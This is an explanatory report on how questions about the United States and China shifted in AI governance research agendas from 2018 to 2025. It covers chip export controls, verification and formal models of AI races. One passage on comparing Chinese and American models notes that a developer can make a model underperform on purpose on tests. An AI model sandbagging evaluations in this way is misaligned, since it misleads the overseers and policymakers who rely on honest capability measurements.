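# How US–China questions changed in AI governance research agendas, 2018 to 2025

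## Background: the researchers, their agendas and the US–China setting

AI governance research is the study of the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use advanced AI. Its practitioners come mostly from political science, law, economics and computer science, and the field got its name and first institutions around 2017. Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) distinguished the field from AI safety, which addresses the technical question of how to build AI. Governance researchers study the institutions and contexts in which people build and use AI, and try to make it more likely that those people have the goals, incentives, time and training to do so for everyone's benefit. Dafoe used "advanced AI" to mean systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those of 2018. Commercial products have since met that definition.

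AI governance researchers study the United States and China because most of the organisations at the frontier of AI are in one country or the other, and because the two governments distrust each other. Researchers worry about an AI race, a competition in which the advantage of being ahead is large enough to tempt competitors to give up safety for speed. They also argue about the American lead, meaning how far the best US systems are ahead of the best Chinese ones in capability or time. In 2018 they mostly asked abstract questions, such as why rivals race and how great powers might agree to stop. By 2025 much of the work dealt with specific subjects, such as US controls on chip exports, China's own AI rules, and unofficial talks between experts from the two countries.

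### What a research agenda is for

Much of the evidence comes from research agendas, which are published documents that list the questions their authors think researchers should work on. Most agendas answer few of them. Dafoe wrote his to introduce researchers to the field. He conceded that reading it could feel like standing in front of a firehose, and warned newcomers that getting up to speed might still take several months.

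Agendas also influence hiring and funding. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which Dafoe founded, expects its senior recruits to define an agenda and bring other people into the work, according to its *Research Fellow* job description. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, publishes its agenda as a snapshot of current priorities and includes the areas where it wants to hire and find collaborators. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, lists technical questions to show applicants which projects are in scope for that year's grants, although the organisation also welcomes proposals that don't exactly match a listed question. When Singapore's government convened the meeting behind *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it wanted public and private investment in safety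 research to keep pace with investment in capabilities. These last two documents are more about safety research than governance, but a student or grant officer can use a governance agenda in the same way.

An agenda is good evidence of what its authors thought worth asking at the time, some evidence of what younger researchers would do next, and poor evidence of what anyone actually did. Barnett and Scher (2025), for example, list about 400 questions in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* and expect to make progress on only a small subset of them. An agenda also does not always show how much its author cared about each question. Dafoe chose not to rank his because he thought researchers should specialise according to comparative advantage, and he admitted that some topics outside his expertise got less room than they deserved.

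Authors also write for particular readers. Dafoe concentrated on extreme risks partly because he was addressing scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already put such risks first, many of them in Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Barnett and Scher address both the AI governance field and the US national security community. Somebody writing for defence officials will naturally phrase a question about China differently from somebody writing for philanthropists, even if the two hold the same views, so any comparison of agendas across the years has to allow for differences in audience.

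### Who writes them

GovAI has the longest continuous record. Dafoe, a political scientist, founded it at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in 2018. GovAI describes a group at Yale from 2016 and another at Oxford from 2017 as its predecessors, and claims that its 2018 agenda helped to define the field. When the group left Oxford in 2021, it said it was leaving because DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had offered Dafoe a senior post and the university would not let him hold both positions. GovAI is now an independent non-profit, and much of its work is training. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 74 people on its three-month fellowship that year, a research team that grew from 11 to 17, and former participants who went to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute.

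GovAI's *About us* page from January 2019 lists China's AI strategy among the group's more immediate policy topics, alongside the malicious use of AI. Any later shift in the field towards questions about China was uneven. In 2025, GovAI's main lines of research were risk management, threat modelling, US policy, the economics of AI, the design of regulation, and AI agents. None was about China as such, though the work on US policy included export promotion and the cost of building data centres in the United Arab Emirates.

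Washington think tanks, the second kind of author, write for officials and legislators, usually about pending decisions. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the Center for a New American Security specialise in security. RAND, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace are older and cover more subjects, and all three employ people who work on AI and China. GovAI names CSET and RAND among the employers of its former researchers.

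The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, campaigns more openly. It was founded in 2000 and for most of its history did technical research into how to keep very capable AI under control. From mid-2023 it shifted its effort towards policy and public communication. Barnett and Scher wrote their agenda there, and they openly want an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI development. That preference shapes their questions more than any preferred outcome shapes Dafoe's.

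Finally, some groups focus mainly on China. Concordia AI describes itself as a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. Its staff publish research on AI safety in China and manage dealings with the United Nations, international AI summits and unofficial dialogues between experts, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's staff profile *Kwan Yee Ng*.

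These authors are more connected than they look. Brian Tse, who founded and runs Concordia AI, was also a policy affiliate of GovAI in April 2025, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *Brian Tse* (2025). In 2018 Dafoe thanked about forty people for comments and conversations, including Tse; Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI; Helen Toner, who joined CSET when it opened the following year; and Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field. So when two agendas agree that a question matters, their agreement is weaker evidence than if strangers had written them.

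### Why advanced chips matter

Training a large AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its output comes closer to what its developers want. Each step is simple arithmetic, but there are so many that ordinary processors would take far too long. Specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia, do huge numbers of these operations at once. Barnett and Scher write that training a frontier model requires many thousands of advanced chips. Running a finished model also takes chips, since every answer requires computation. Researchers call the processing power used for training and running models "compute".

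Governments are interested in compute because it is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Algorithms can be emailed across borders, but chips are physical objects, and very few companies can make the best ones. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands sells. A step in a supply chain is a chokepoint if it has so few suppliers that a government can cut others off from it. Governments usually do this with export controls, which are rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods, software or services to foreign buyers. Compute governance is the broader term for any use of the supply, location or monitoring of AI chips to influence who can develop advanced AI.

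Experts disagree about how much chips explain the gap between American and Chinese AI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that the heads of China's top laboratories had been open about their shortage of compute, and that some had said they might never catch up. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the same paper that money mattered as well: investors valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion, and the leading Chinese AI companies on the stock market at about $20 billion. Both explanations can be true, but they have different implications for policy because a chip rule does not directly affect a shortage of capital.

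### Three kinds of talks

Diplomats classify international talks by who takes part. In Track I talks, officials speak for their governments. Track II talks include only private experts, such as academics, retired officials and company scientists. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts, and serving officials often attend in a personal capacity.

Officials can commit their governments but have to keep to official positions. Private experts are free to float proposals and drop them, though they can't promise anything on a government's behalf. This affects work on verification, the methods by which one party to an agreement checks that the other is keeping it. Two groups of scientists could use a Track II meeting to work out how each country might inspect the other's data centres, but inspections couldn't begin until the governments agreed to them in a Track I meeting. The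 division between officials and private experts is not always clear in practice. Tse, who represents no government, spoke at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, which governments had convened.

### The events in order

High-level official talks on the dangers of AI began at a meeting near San Francisco in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times, which covers them up to the eve of President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Trump and President Xi Jinping met twice more that autumn, as The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Lower-level negotiators also discussed AI during trade consultations in the days before the September summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

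The White House now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of any kind because Trump thinks that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far beyond human ability, so the word can mislead in the American documents of that autumn. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) is about AI in general. The same applies to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

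| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2017 | China's State Council publishes a national AI plan that aims for world leadership by 2030. |
| October 2022 | The US Commerce Department restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park; the United States and China both sign its declaration. |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi meet at Woodside, California, and discuss the dangers of AI. |
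| May 2024 | American and Chinese officials hold talks on AI in Geneva. |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, meeting in Peru, agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. |
| January 2025 | Donald Trump succeeds Joe Biden as US president. |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing, after officials explore reviving talks on an emergency channel for AI. |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi, meeting in Washington, agree on an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. |
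| November 2026 | After a third meeting, in Shenzhen, Bessent reports an agreement that humans must stay involved in military AI decisions. |

Dafoe finished the first draft of his agenda in July 2017, the month of the Chinese plan, and published the full version four years before the chip controls. Barnett and Scher published theirs four months after Trump took office. This order is consistent with the simple explanation that governments acted and researchers followed. On this view, policy made some questions more tractable, meaning that more work on them was more likely to change what happens. For example, once a government has an export rule, it needs people who can tell it whether the rule works.

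But the dates also fit other explanations. Ben Garfinkel, who now directs GovAI, recalls that when the group began, the most impressive AI systems were "more or less toys". As the technology became powerful, researchers might have turned to concrete questions about the two leading countries whatever either government did. The authors and their readers changed too, so an agenda from 2018 and one from 2025 may differ partly because one was written in Oxford and the other in Berkeley, or because one was written for philanthropists and the other for defence officials.

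## What the agendas asked about the United States and China

Dafoe's 53-page agenda from August 2018 mentions China in seven sentences of the main text and a few footnotes. Most of his questions about rivalry would have applied equally to any two powerful states. In May 2025 Barnett and Scher asked how good China's best AI chips were, how many its factories could produce, and what smugglers were bringing in. The difference is hard to explain because different people wrote the two documents for different readers.

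### Dafoe's agenda of August 2018

Dafoe divided AI governance research into three clusters and compared them to the work of building a new city. The technical landscape covers what AI systems could do, how soon, and how much it would cost to make them safe, much as a builder studies the price and strength of steel. AI politics studies groups that want different things and can easily harm one another, like a city's developers, residents and businesses. Ideal governance, which he considered the least developed cluster, is like a master plan that all of these groups might accept.

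In "AI Governance: A Research Agenda" (2018), Allan Dafoe put the questions about relations between states under AI politics, in nine pages split between political economy and security. Under political economy, he asked whether a few companies would capture most of the value of AI, whether governments would respond by backing national champions, and whether a country such as Canada could keep the returns on its own research or would lose its talent to Silicon Valley. He thought these questions would matter most until AI offered a strategic military benefit, after which security would probably come first.

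Three of the agenda's seven sentences on China are in the pages on political economy. Dafoe reported that some people in the United States and Europe worried that China was using its market power to extract technical knowledge from Western companies, and he thought this worry was arguably the motive for President Trump's trade war. He cited China's exclusion of Google and Facebook, along with European rulings against Apple and Google, as examples of governments trying to build up domestic companies. He then asked how large an advantage China had over other advanced countries in directing its economy, collecting and sharing its citizens' data, and shutting out competitors, and what the United States could and would do to reinforce its lead. These questions are the closest the agenda comes to asking about the two countries as rivals.

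Dafoe wrote less about China in the pages on security. They cover near-term military uses of AI, how a state might take control of research, races, and how to avoid or end them. In the part on races, he wrote about a leading team and its rivals without naming the United States or China in the main text. A footnote discusses "Sputnik moments", public shocks like the one Americans felt when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. He thought the closest so far was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, though mostly for people in China, Japan, South Korea and other places that esteem the game. In discussing how to end a race, he found some hope in China's relations with the West, which were fairly good by the standards of earlier arms races.

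The other three sentences that mention either country are in different sections. In his overview, he asked how much it matters whether the leader is in a particular country, "e.g. the US or China". In the section on the technical landscape, he called China poorly understood and potentially pivotal, and said that researchers were trying especially hard to learn about its inputs, capabilities and performance. In a footnote to that section, he wondered whether China could lead the world in AI without becoming more open in its science. In the section on domestic politics, he pointed out that AI might change the character of the Chinese and American governments, for example through surveillance, and so change who the main players are.

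Specialist work on China already existed. Dafoe referred his readers to *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, which Jeffrey Ding had published through the same Oxford institute in March 2018. The agenda was abstract because Dafoe separated two kinds of work, not because his colleagues were ignoring China. Some people would find out what China was doing, while others would work out how races start and end, and the second group could do most of that without knowing much about Chinese companies.

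One of Dafoe's questions could cover export controls on chips. He asked what models existed for wholly or partly closing off AI research or "assets (like compute)", what their pros and cons were, when a state should step in, and what legal tools it had. He asked because, if a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, leaders should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading. He also listed compute first among the likely inputs to AI progress, and cited an OpenAI estimate that the amount used to train leading systems was doubling every three and a half months. But he wrote nothing about who makes chips or about denying them to any particular country, and the rest of the passage containing the question is about governments taking control of domestic companies.

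### A reading list from the same summer

A month before the agenda came out, Remco Zwetsloot (2018) collected readings on AI and international security in *Syllabus*. The list grew out of a two-week research bootcamp on arms control and arms races that he had run at Yale that May. He meant it for newcomers from computer science and for students of international relations who were curious about AI.

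Zwetsloot organised the list in three parts. The first covers current work on AI and security. The second covers theory, with readings on bargaining, verification, signalling, deterrence, the balance between attack and defence, and international institutions. The third and longest applies all this to arms control, races, analogies with other technologies, and governments' use of technology. Zwetsloot warned that almost none of the theoretical readings mentioned AI, and he advised readers to pause occasionally and think how the same problems might arise with AI. He could offer only three papers on AI races, and he thought none of them went very deep.

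Someone who worked through Zwetsloot's list would probably have learned more about American and Soviet missiles than about Chinese AI. China appears mainly under the heading "Country Strategies", where he listed four readings: a translation of the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan, a few pages from the US Congressional Research Service, Ding's report, and a study of AI in the Chinese military by Elsa Kania. He also recommended Ding's newsletter, ChinAI. But he told readers they could safely skip the whole subsection until they had more feel for arms control and races. China also appears as a historical case, in an article about whether the United States should have attacked the Chinese nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

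Zwetsloot conceded that the readings were heavily skewed towards a Western perspective and had little on international economic competition or industrial policy. Dafoe said more about China under those subjects than under any other, so the syllabus is more abstract than Dafoe's agenda on this point. The syllabus is only weak evidence that the abstractness was more than Dafoe's personal style, because the two men did not work independently. Each thanked the other for comments, and Zwetsloot assigned the unpublished agenda as reading.

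### MIRI's agenda of May 2025

Barnett and Scher sorted their questions under four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI, whereas Dafoe had arranged his by academic subject. They added a chapter of questions that matter in several of the scenarios. They also labelled the questions that US government officials or AI company staff could answer best, usually because those people have information or influence that outsiders lack. They starred the questions they thought especially important, which, with their sub-questions, make up about 40 per cent of the total.

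Barnett and Scher's summary table of starred questions has 18 entries. Eight name the United States or its government, and only one names China: whether the US government can prevent China from gaining enough compute to have dangerous models. This count understates China's importance, because another starred question is how to measure the American lead, and most of the parts they break it into are about Chinese AI.

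The agendas first ask how good the best Chinese chips are, how many China's factories can make, how long it would take to make more, and how many restricted chips are smuggled in. They also ask whether China could slow chip-making elsewhere by withholding raw minerals. The next questions are about Chinese AI models and the companies that build them. The agendas call for clean comparisons with American models on standard tests, but warn that a developer can make a model underperform on purpose. They also ask how likely Chinese projects are to get American model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, by buying them, stealing them, or using weights that an American company has released openly.

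Some of these questions are work for an intelligence service, and Barnett and Scher label them that way. They suggest building a spy network, tracking data centres, and watching for AI experts who have disappeared from public view or stopped publishing. Academics can answer some of the other questions using public information. Dafoe also wanted to know about China's capabilities, but his agenda has no list like this.

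Barnett and Scher ask what export controls should accomplish, where they are failing, and whether they should cover model weights and secret algorithms as well as chips and chipmaking machines. They also list ways the controls might backfire. A shortage of chips might push engineers to develop more efficient algorithms. Buyers might turn to Chinese chips, and China might build its own supply chain faster, which would leave the United States unable to put monitoring devices in the chips China uses. Controls might also antagonise China, alienate allies and hurt the American chip industry.

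Barnett and Scher want a halt to frontier AI development, and they don't endorse racing for unilateral advantage, which they describe as highly dangerous. They ask about the American lead partly because they think a race is likely anyway, and partly because the size of the lead affects how a halt could happen. If the lead is large, American companies could stop first and use the time for diplomacy and for working out verification. If it is small or doesn't exist, Barnett and Scher think the United States would probably have to arrange a simultaneous pause with China. They also ask about "breakout time", which is how long a country would need to do something an agreement forbids. For example, they ask how long China or North Korea would take to produce a chip comparable to Nvidia's H100. The answer could help a defence official plan a blockade of chips or a diplomat decide how often inspectors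 need to visit.

| Document | What it covers on the two countries | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot, July 2018 | National AI strategies; how theories of arms control and arms races might apply to AI | Country to read up on, and one historical case |
| Dafoe, August 2018 | China's advantages in data and market size; how the United States might reinforce its lead; whether the leader's nationality matters | Economic competitor; poorly understood power; possible partner in cooperation |
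| Barnett and Scher, May 2025 | Size of the American lead; Chinese chips, models and companies; smuggling and export controls; whether a pause must include China | Competitor; target of controls; possible saboteur; negotiating partner |

The table contains almost nothing about China as a regulator. None of the agendas has a section on Chinese AI law. Barnett and Scher's list of questions about Chinese companies has only one about regulation, which is whether it substantially hinders AI developers, and they ask the same about American developers. They could have asked more, because China had had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. The people who study those rules mostly wrote about them elsewhere, so a reader who relied on the agendas alone would miss one of the field's largest bodies of work on China.

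### Old questions about new objects

Much of the 2018 agenda reappears in the later one as questions specifically about China. Dafoe thought the main inputs to AI were probably compute, talent, data, insight and money, and he wanted researchers to measure how much of each the leading countries and organisations had. Barnett and Scher ask about the same five inputs in China: how much compute and capital Chinese companies have, how strong their research teams are, how hard it is for them to get good datasets, and how good their algorithmic improvements are.

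Data, one of the five, has changed its meaning. In 2018 China's advantage in data was thought to come from a large population whose records the state could collect and share. By 2025 Barnett and Scher were thinking of data for fine-tuning a finished model and of simulated environments in which a model practises tasks. A large population is less obviously useful for producing either. Concerns about technology transfer have also changed. Dafoe mentioned Western companies that gave up knowledge to enter the Chinese market, whereas Barnett and Scher are concerned with hacking, smuggling and open release.

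Questions about verification moved from software to hardware. Dafoe asked whether outsiders could observe that an AI system was safe without intruding too much, and whether one could separate a machine's objectives from its capabilities, so that inspectors could check its objectives without learning secrets about its capabilities. Most of the verification questions in Barnett and Scher's later agenda are about chips. They ask how one country could check that another has declared all its data centres, and they suggest physical inspections, continuous monitoring or chips that report their location. They also ask whether monitors could detect a training run from the power grid nearby. This is a narrower problem than Dafoe's, because an inspector who has counted every chip in a data centre still doesn't know whether the system trained on them is safe.

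The nuclear comparison has lasted too. Dafoe considered an agency with the power to rule on violations and authorise sanctions, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Barnett and Scher give "an IAEA for AI" as an example of an institution that might oversee an international shutdown. They also mark with a star the question of what could reduce racing between nations, which would have fitted in Dafoe's agenda. Researchers were still asking abstract questions in 2025, and those at MIRI had added a long list of factual ones, whose answers they hoped would help with the abstract ones.

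### How much of the difference comes from the authors

Dafoe wrote the 2018 agenda and Barnett and Scher wrote the 2025 one, so differences between the two agendas may reflect their different authors rather than a change in the field. One way to check is to ask, for each 2025 question, whether someone could have asked it in 2018.

The 2018 agendas could not have asked some of the later questions. The United States had no broad controls on advanced AI chips for China until October 2022, so it made no sense in 2018 to ask where those controls were failing. The H100 didn't exist then either. The date is enough to explain differences like these, and any author, including Dafoe, would have had to write something different in 2025.

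Other questions, about the supply of chips and the minerals used to make them, could have been asked in 2018 but weren't. A few companies already dominated advanced chipmaking, and China already exported minerals that chipmakers need. Dafoe had noted that a state might close off access to compute, but he didn't extend the idea to chip factories. He may have thought the subject unimportant or outside his expertise, or hardly anyone in the field may have known enough about semiconductors at the time to ask a good question. The documents don't show which explanation is right.

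Some questions differ mostly in wording. Dafoe asked what tools might allow a leading team to keep its lead, and whether it would make a difference if the team were a state. Barnett and Scher asked "How do you ensure the US lead?" Barnett and Scher were writing partly for the American national security community, whose members presumably want the United States to lead. For other readers, they might well have left the country out. The constant mention of the United States in the 2025 agenda is therefore rather weak evidence that researchers' views had changed. The questions about smuggling and chip factories are better evidence, because the 2018 agenda has no equivalent questions, even in different words.

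Comparing one institution's agendas over time would be a cleaner test, but the two obvious candidates, MIRI and GovAI, don't give a clear result. MIRI was still doing technical research in 2018, so it has no governance agenda from that year to compare with its later one. GovAI worked on governance at both dates, but China had dropped out of its main lines of research by 2025. If the comparison ended with GovAI's research instead of MIRI's agenda, the field would seem to have moved towards American policy and the design of regulation, and only incidentally towards China. MIRI's agenda therefore shows what one group with a strong view about halting AI thought it needed to know, and can't represent the whole field.

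The people named in the agendas are a little more informative. In 2018 Dafoe singled out Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, for helpful comments. Barnett and Scher name Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, as one of two writers whose ideas lie behind their scenario of an American race for dominance. Amodei may have believed much the same all along, since an acknowledgement doesn't show what he thought about China in 2018. Barnett and Scher also cite Dafoe and people from his circle. They cite Dafoe and Ben Garfinkel on the balance between attack and defence, and they cite Jade Leung, whom both Dafoe and Zwetsloot had thanked, on the history of nationalisation. The later agenda partly descends from the earlier one, so the break between them is less sharp than the change of institution suggests.

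Two dates are also too few to show when the change happened, but the references in the later agenda help somewhat. Barnett and Scher cite 2021 work by Khan and colleagues on bottlenecks in the chip supply chain, published the year before the American controls, and 2023 studies of chip smuggling, published the year after. They name two works from 2024, *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, as the most similar to their own, so they didn't think of their approach as new. On this evidence, interest in chips was growing before the controls, and interest in how people evade the controls came soon after them.

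## The AI race: from models of unnamed teams to scenarios about two states

Researchers had studied how to reduce racing between nations for more than a decade before Barnett and Scher starred the question. Most of that earlier work names no country and consists of small mathematical models in which "teams" or "states" decide how careful to be. These models can be used to check later claims about the United States and China.

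### What counts as a race

Dafoe defined a technology race by the large gains that come from being ahead of the others, and he thought competitors might sacrifice safety, transparency and democratic control for those gains. An AI race in this sense requires both that being ahead brings a large reward and that being careful slows a competitor down.

Ordinary commercial competition usually differs from a race in the rewards for coming second, in who bears the cost of failure, or in both. The second company to sell a new kind of phone can still make a good profit, and if its batteries catch fire, the company bears much of the cost. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, uses the term "unsafe development race" for cases where competition pushes teams into risks that society would consider irresponsible, even though each team may know about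 the danger. By that definition, two AI companies competing for customers are racing only if the competition makes them less careful than everyone else would want.

In a military arms race, states usually build more of a weapon they already know how to make, and the main dangers are war and wasted money. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager call this a quantitative race and contrast it with a qualitative one, in which states compete to build something new. In a qualitative race, development can cause a disaster without any war, as when anthrax escaped from a Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Governments have more control over this danger, because a government can slow its own research programme but can't decide alone whether there will be a war.

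AI doesn't fit neatly into either category. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), compares it to electricity or the combustion engine, and predicts many overlapping arms races rather than a single contest between the United States and China. The models below describe a race to be first to build one very powerful system, so they are of little use for understanding competition over chatbot sales or drone numbers.

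### How the basic model works

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that several later ones build on. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published the paper as a technical report, and *AI & Society* printed it in 2016.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so any increase in safety lowers the score by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's AI is switched on, so the losers' precautions don't affect this probability.

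In the model, each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, it doesn't care who builds the AI. At e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Tomasik (2013) described the e = 0 case for two real countries, writing that the race would be pointless if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won.

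Suppose two teams each know the other's capability. Let d be the gap between the leader's capability and the laggard's, and let s be the leader's safety level.

1. If the laggard stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s. The laggard values that success at 1 − e, so staying behind is worth (1 − e)s.
2. To overtake, the laggard has to make up the gap d by taking fewer precautions than the leader. Its own safety level must be below s − d, so overtaking is worth slightly less than s − d.
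3. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as s − d is no greater than (1 − e)s. This simplifies to s ≤ d/e.
4. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing first place, so it chooses s = d/e. If d is greater than e, it can afford complete safety, and s = 1.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The laggard gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by staying behind and just under 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by overtaking, so it stays behind. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.5, the laggard could overtake at a level just under 0.3 and get more than the 0.25 it would get by staying behind, so the leader would lose.

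Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, including the cap at 1, with only a brief explanation. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who later generalised the 2013 model, recover the formula as a special case. They also work out the laggard's safety level, which is (1 − e)d/e, or 0.2 in the example. At that level its score equals the leader's. The laggard never wins, but the leader would fall behind if it were any safer.

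In the formula, either halving enmity to 0.25 or widening the gap to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety to 0.8. A gap of 0.2 means that the leader could add 0.2 to its safety level and still match a rival that added nothing, not that it is ahead by two months or by 20 per cent on a test. Nobody has measured d or e for the United States and China in these units, so the numbers are not forecasts. The model also assumes that safety always reduces performance, which is doubtful if customers and armies prefer AI that does what they tell it to.

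### Why more information can make things worse

The result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues was about what the teams know. They compared three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and everybody knows everything. To find the overall danger in each, they drew every team's capability at random from a range between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill counts for a lot and cutting corners for relatively little. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

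| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race or just endanger a victory it would have had anyway. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, so a reckless team can win only when both are weak. If capabilities are public, a reckless team can win whenever the two are close, even if both are very good. That is more likely when μ is large, which is why public information is the most dangerous case in the first row. In the third row, where enmity is lower, public information is safer than private information.

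This complicates a research agenda aimed at measuring the American lead. An accurate estimate would help someone planning a pause. But if the two governments were hostile enough and the estimate showed them that the gap was small, then under the model, publishing it could make both of them less careful. Armstrong and colleagues saw a problem with secrecy too, since it can make it harder to build trust.

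Extra teams usually add danger in the model. With μ and e both at 1 and no information, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent. When people apply the model to two countries, "two teams" may be the wrong description, because each country has several AI companies that compete with one another as well as with foreign companies.

For several years, other modellers also left the competitors unnamed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) treats them as firms. In *To regulate or not* (2019), participants who ignore safety move faster through development rounds but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. The setback hurts only the reckless participant, whereas a disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model gives every team a payoff of 0. A large part of what makes their race so bad is that a careless team imposes most of the risk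 on others.

### Is a narrow lead more dangerous?

In 2018 Dafoe wrote that races are plausibly more dangerous when the leader's margin is small. He called this idea important and asked whether it was robust. The formula s = d/e supports it, since the leader's safety falls as the gap shrinks. But Dafoe also cited an economic model by Johannes Hörner in which competition is most intense when the racers are far apart.

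Dafoe later worked on the question with Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), which models two states that learn about a risky technology over time. At each stage, a state can deploy what it has or wait until it understands the technology better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back until it catches up. In those cases, a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, as Dafoe had suspected.

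The answer reverses when the states are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable. Stafford and colleagues compare this laggard to a runner who is some way behind near the end of a race and can win only by cutting a corner. Runners who are level have a fair chance without cheating, and runners who are far behind give up. The shared risk can therefore fall when the laggard draws level, so a country in this situation may not be able to rely on a moderate lead to keep everyone safe.

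They also found that making a technology safer can sometimes increase the total risk. If researchers make the most powerful version somewhat safer, a state may switch to it from a weaker version that it understood well, and the extra danger can outweigh the improvement. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce the risk. Higher enmity, by contrast, either makes no difference in their model or makes a disaster more likely.

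Emery-Xu and colleagues questioned a different assumption of the 2013 model, that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Because research involves luck, they gave the trailing team some chance of winning. A parameter m, which they call decisiveness, sets how much a performance advantage matters. If one state is ahead by g once the performance each gives up for safety is subtracted, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−mg)). For g = 0.2, that is 55 per cent when m = 1 and 98 per cent when m = 20.

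Under most conditions, more decisive races are more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also affects whether public information about capabilities is more dangerous than private information. Once both states know each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners. In the paper's main numerical example, public information is more dangerous only when decisiveness, m, is above about 6. At that level, a performance advantage of 0.2 gives a 77 per cent chance of winning.

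They illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He may have hoped the Americans would give up, but the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. They use Sputnik, also launched in 1957, as an example of a race that was public and close. The Americans gave new priority to their delayed satellite programme and launched a satellite four months later.

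The authors use the atomic bomb as an example of growing decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb was possible, and the United States spent heavily and tested it in 1945 despite fears that it might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the model, but the United States entered the war in December 1941, which would by itself explain much of the hurry. The authors chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases are a weak test of it.

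The conclusion Dafoe asked about is not robust. A narrow lead is most dangerous if both sides can see it and a small advantage is enough to win. Researchers can partly observe the size of the gap in AI, because companies release models that others can test. They know much less about whether a slight lead would be decisive. People who expect the first country with superhuman AI to dominate all the others think it would be, while those who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, like electricity, do not.

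### Does talk of a race help to cause one?

When Tomasik first wrote about an AI arms race in December 2013, a friend warned him that publicity might lead governments to take the idea seriously and start racing sooner. His essay named a race between the United States and China as a reasonable possibility, and quoted a footnote by the philosopher David Chalmers that shows why governments could start racing. Chalmers had asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether the government might try to prevent the creation of advanced AI because of its dangers. They agreed that it wouldn't, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

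Tomasik thought the risk of speaking openly was fairly low. He reasoned that films had already made the idea of superpowerful AI famous, that governments could not design inspections for a technology they knew nothing about, and that officials who heard about the problem decades in advance would have time to negotiate. He called his view a gut feeling and said he was open to persuasion.

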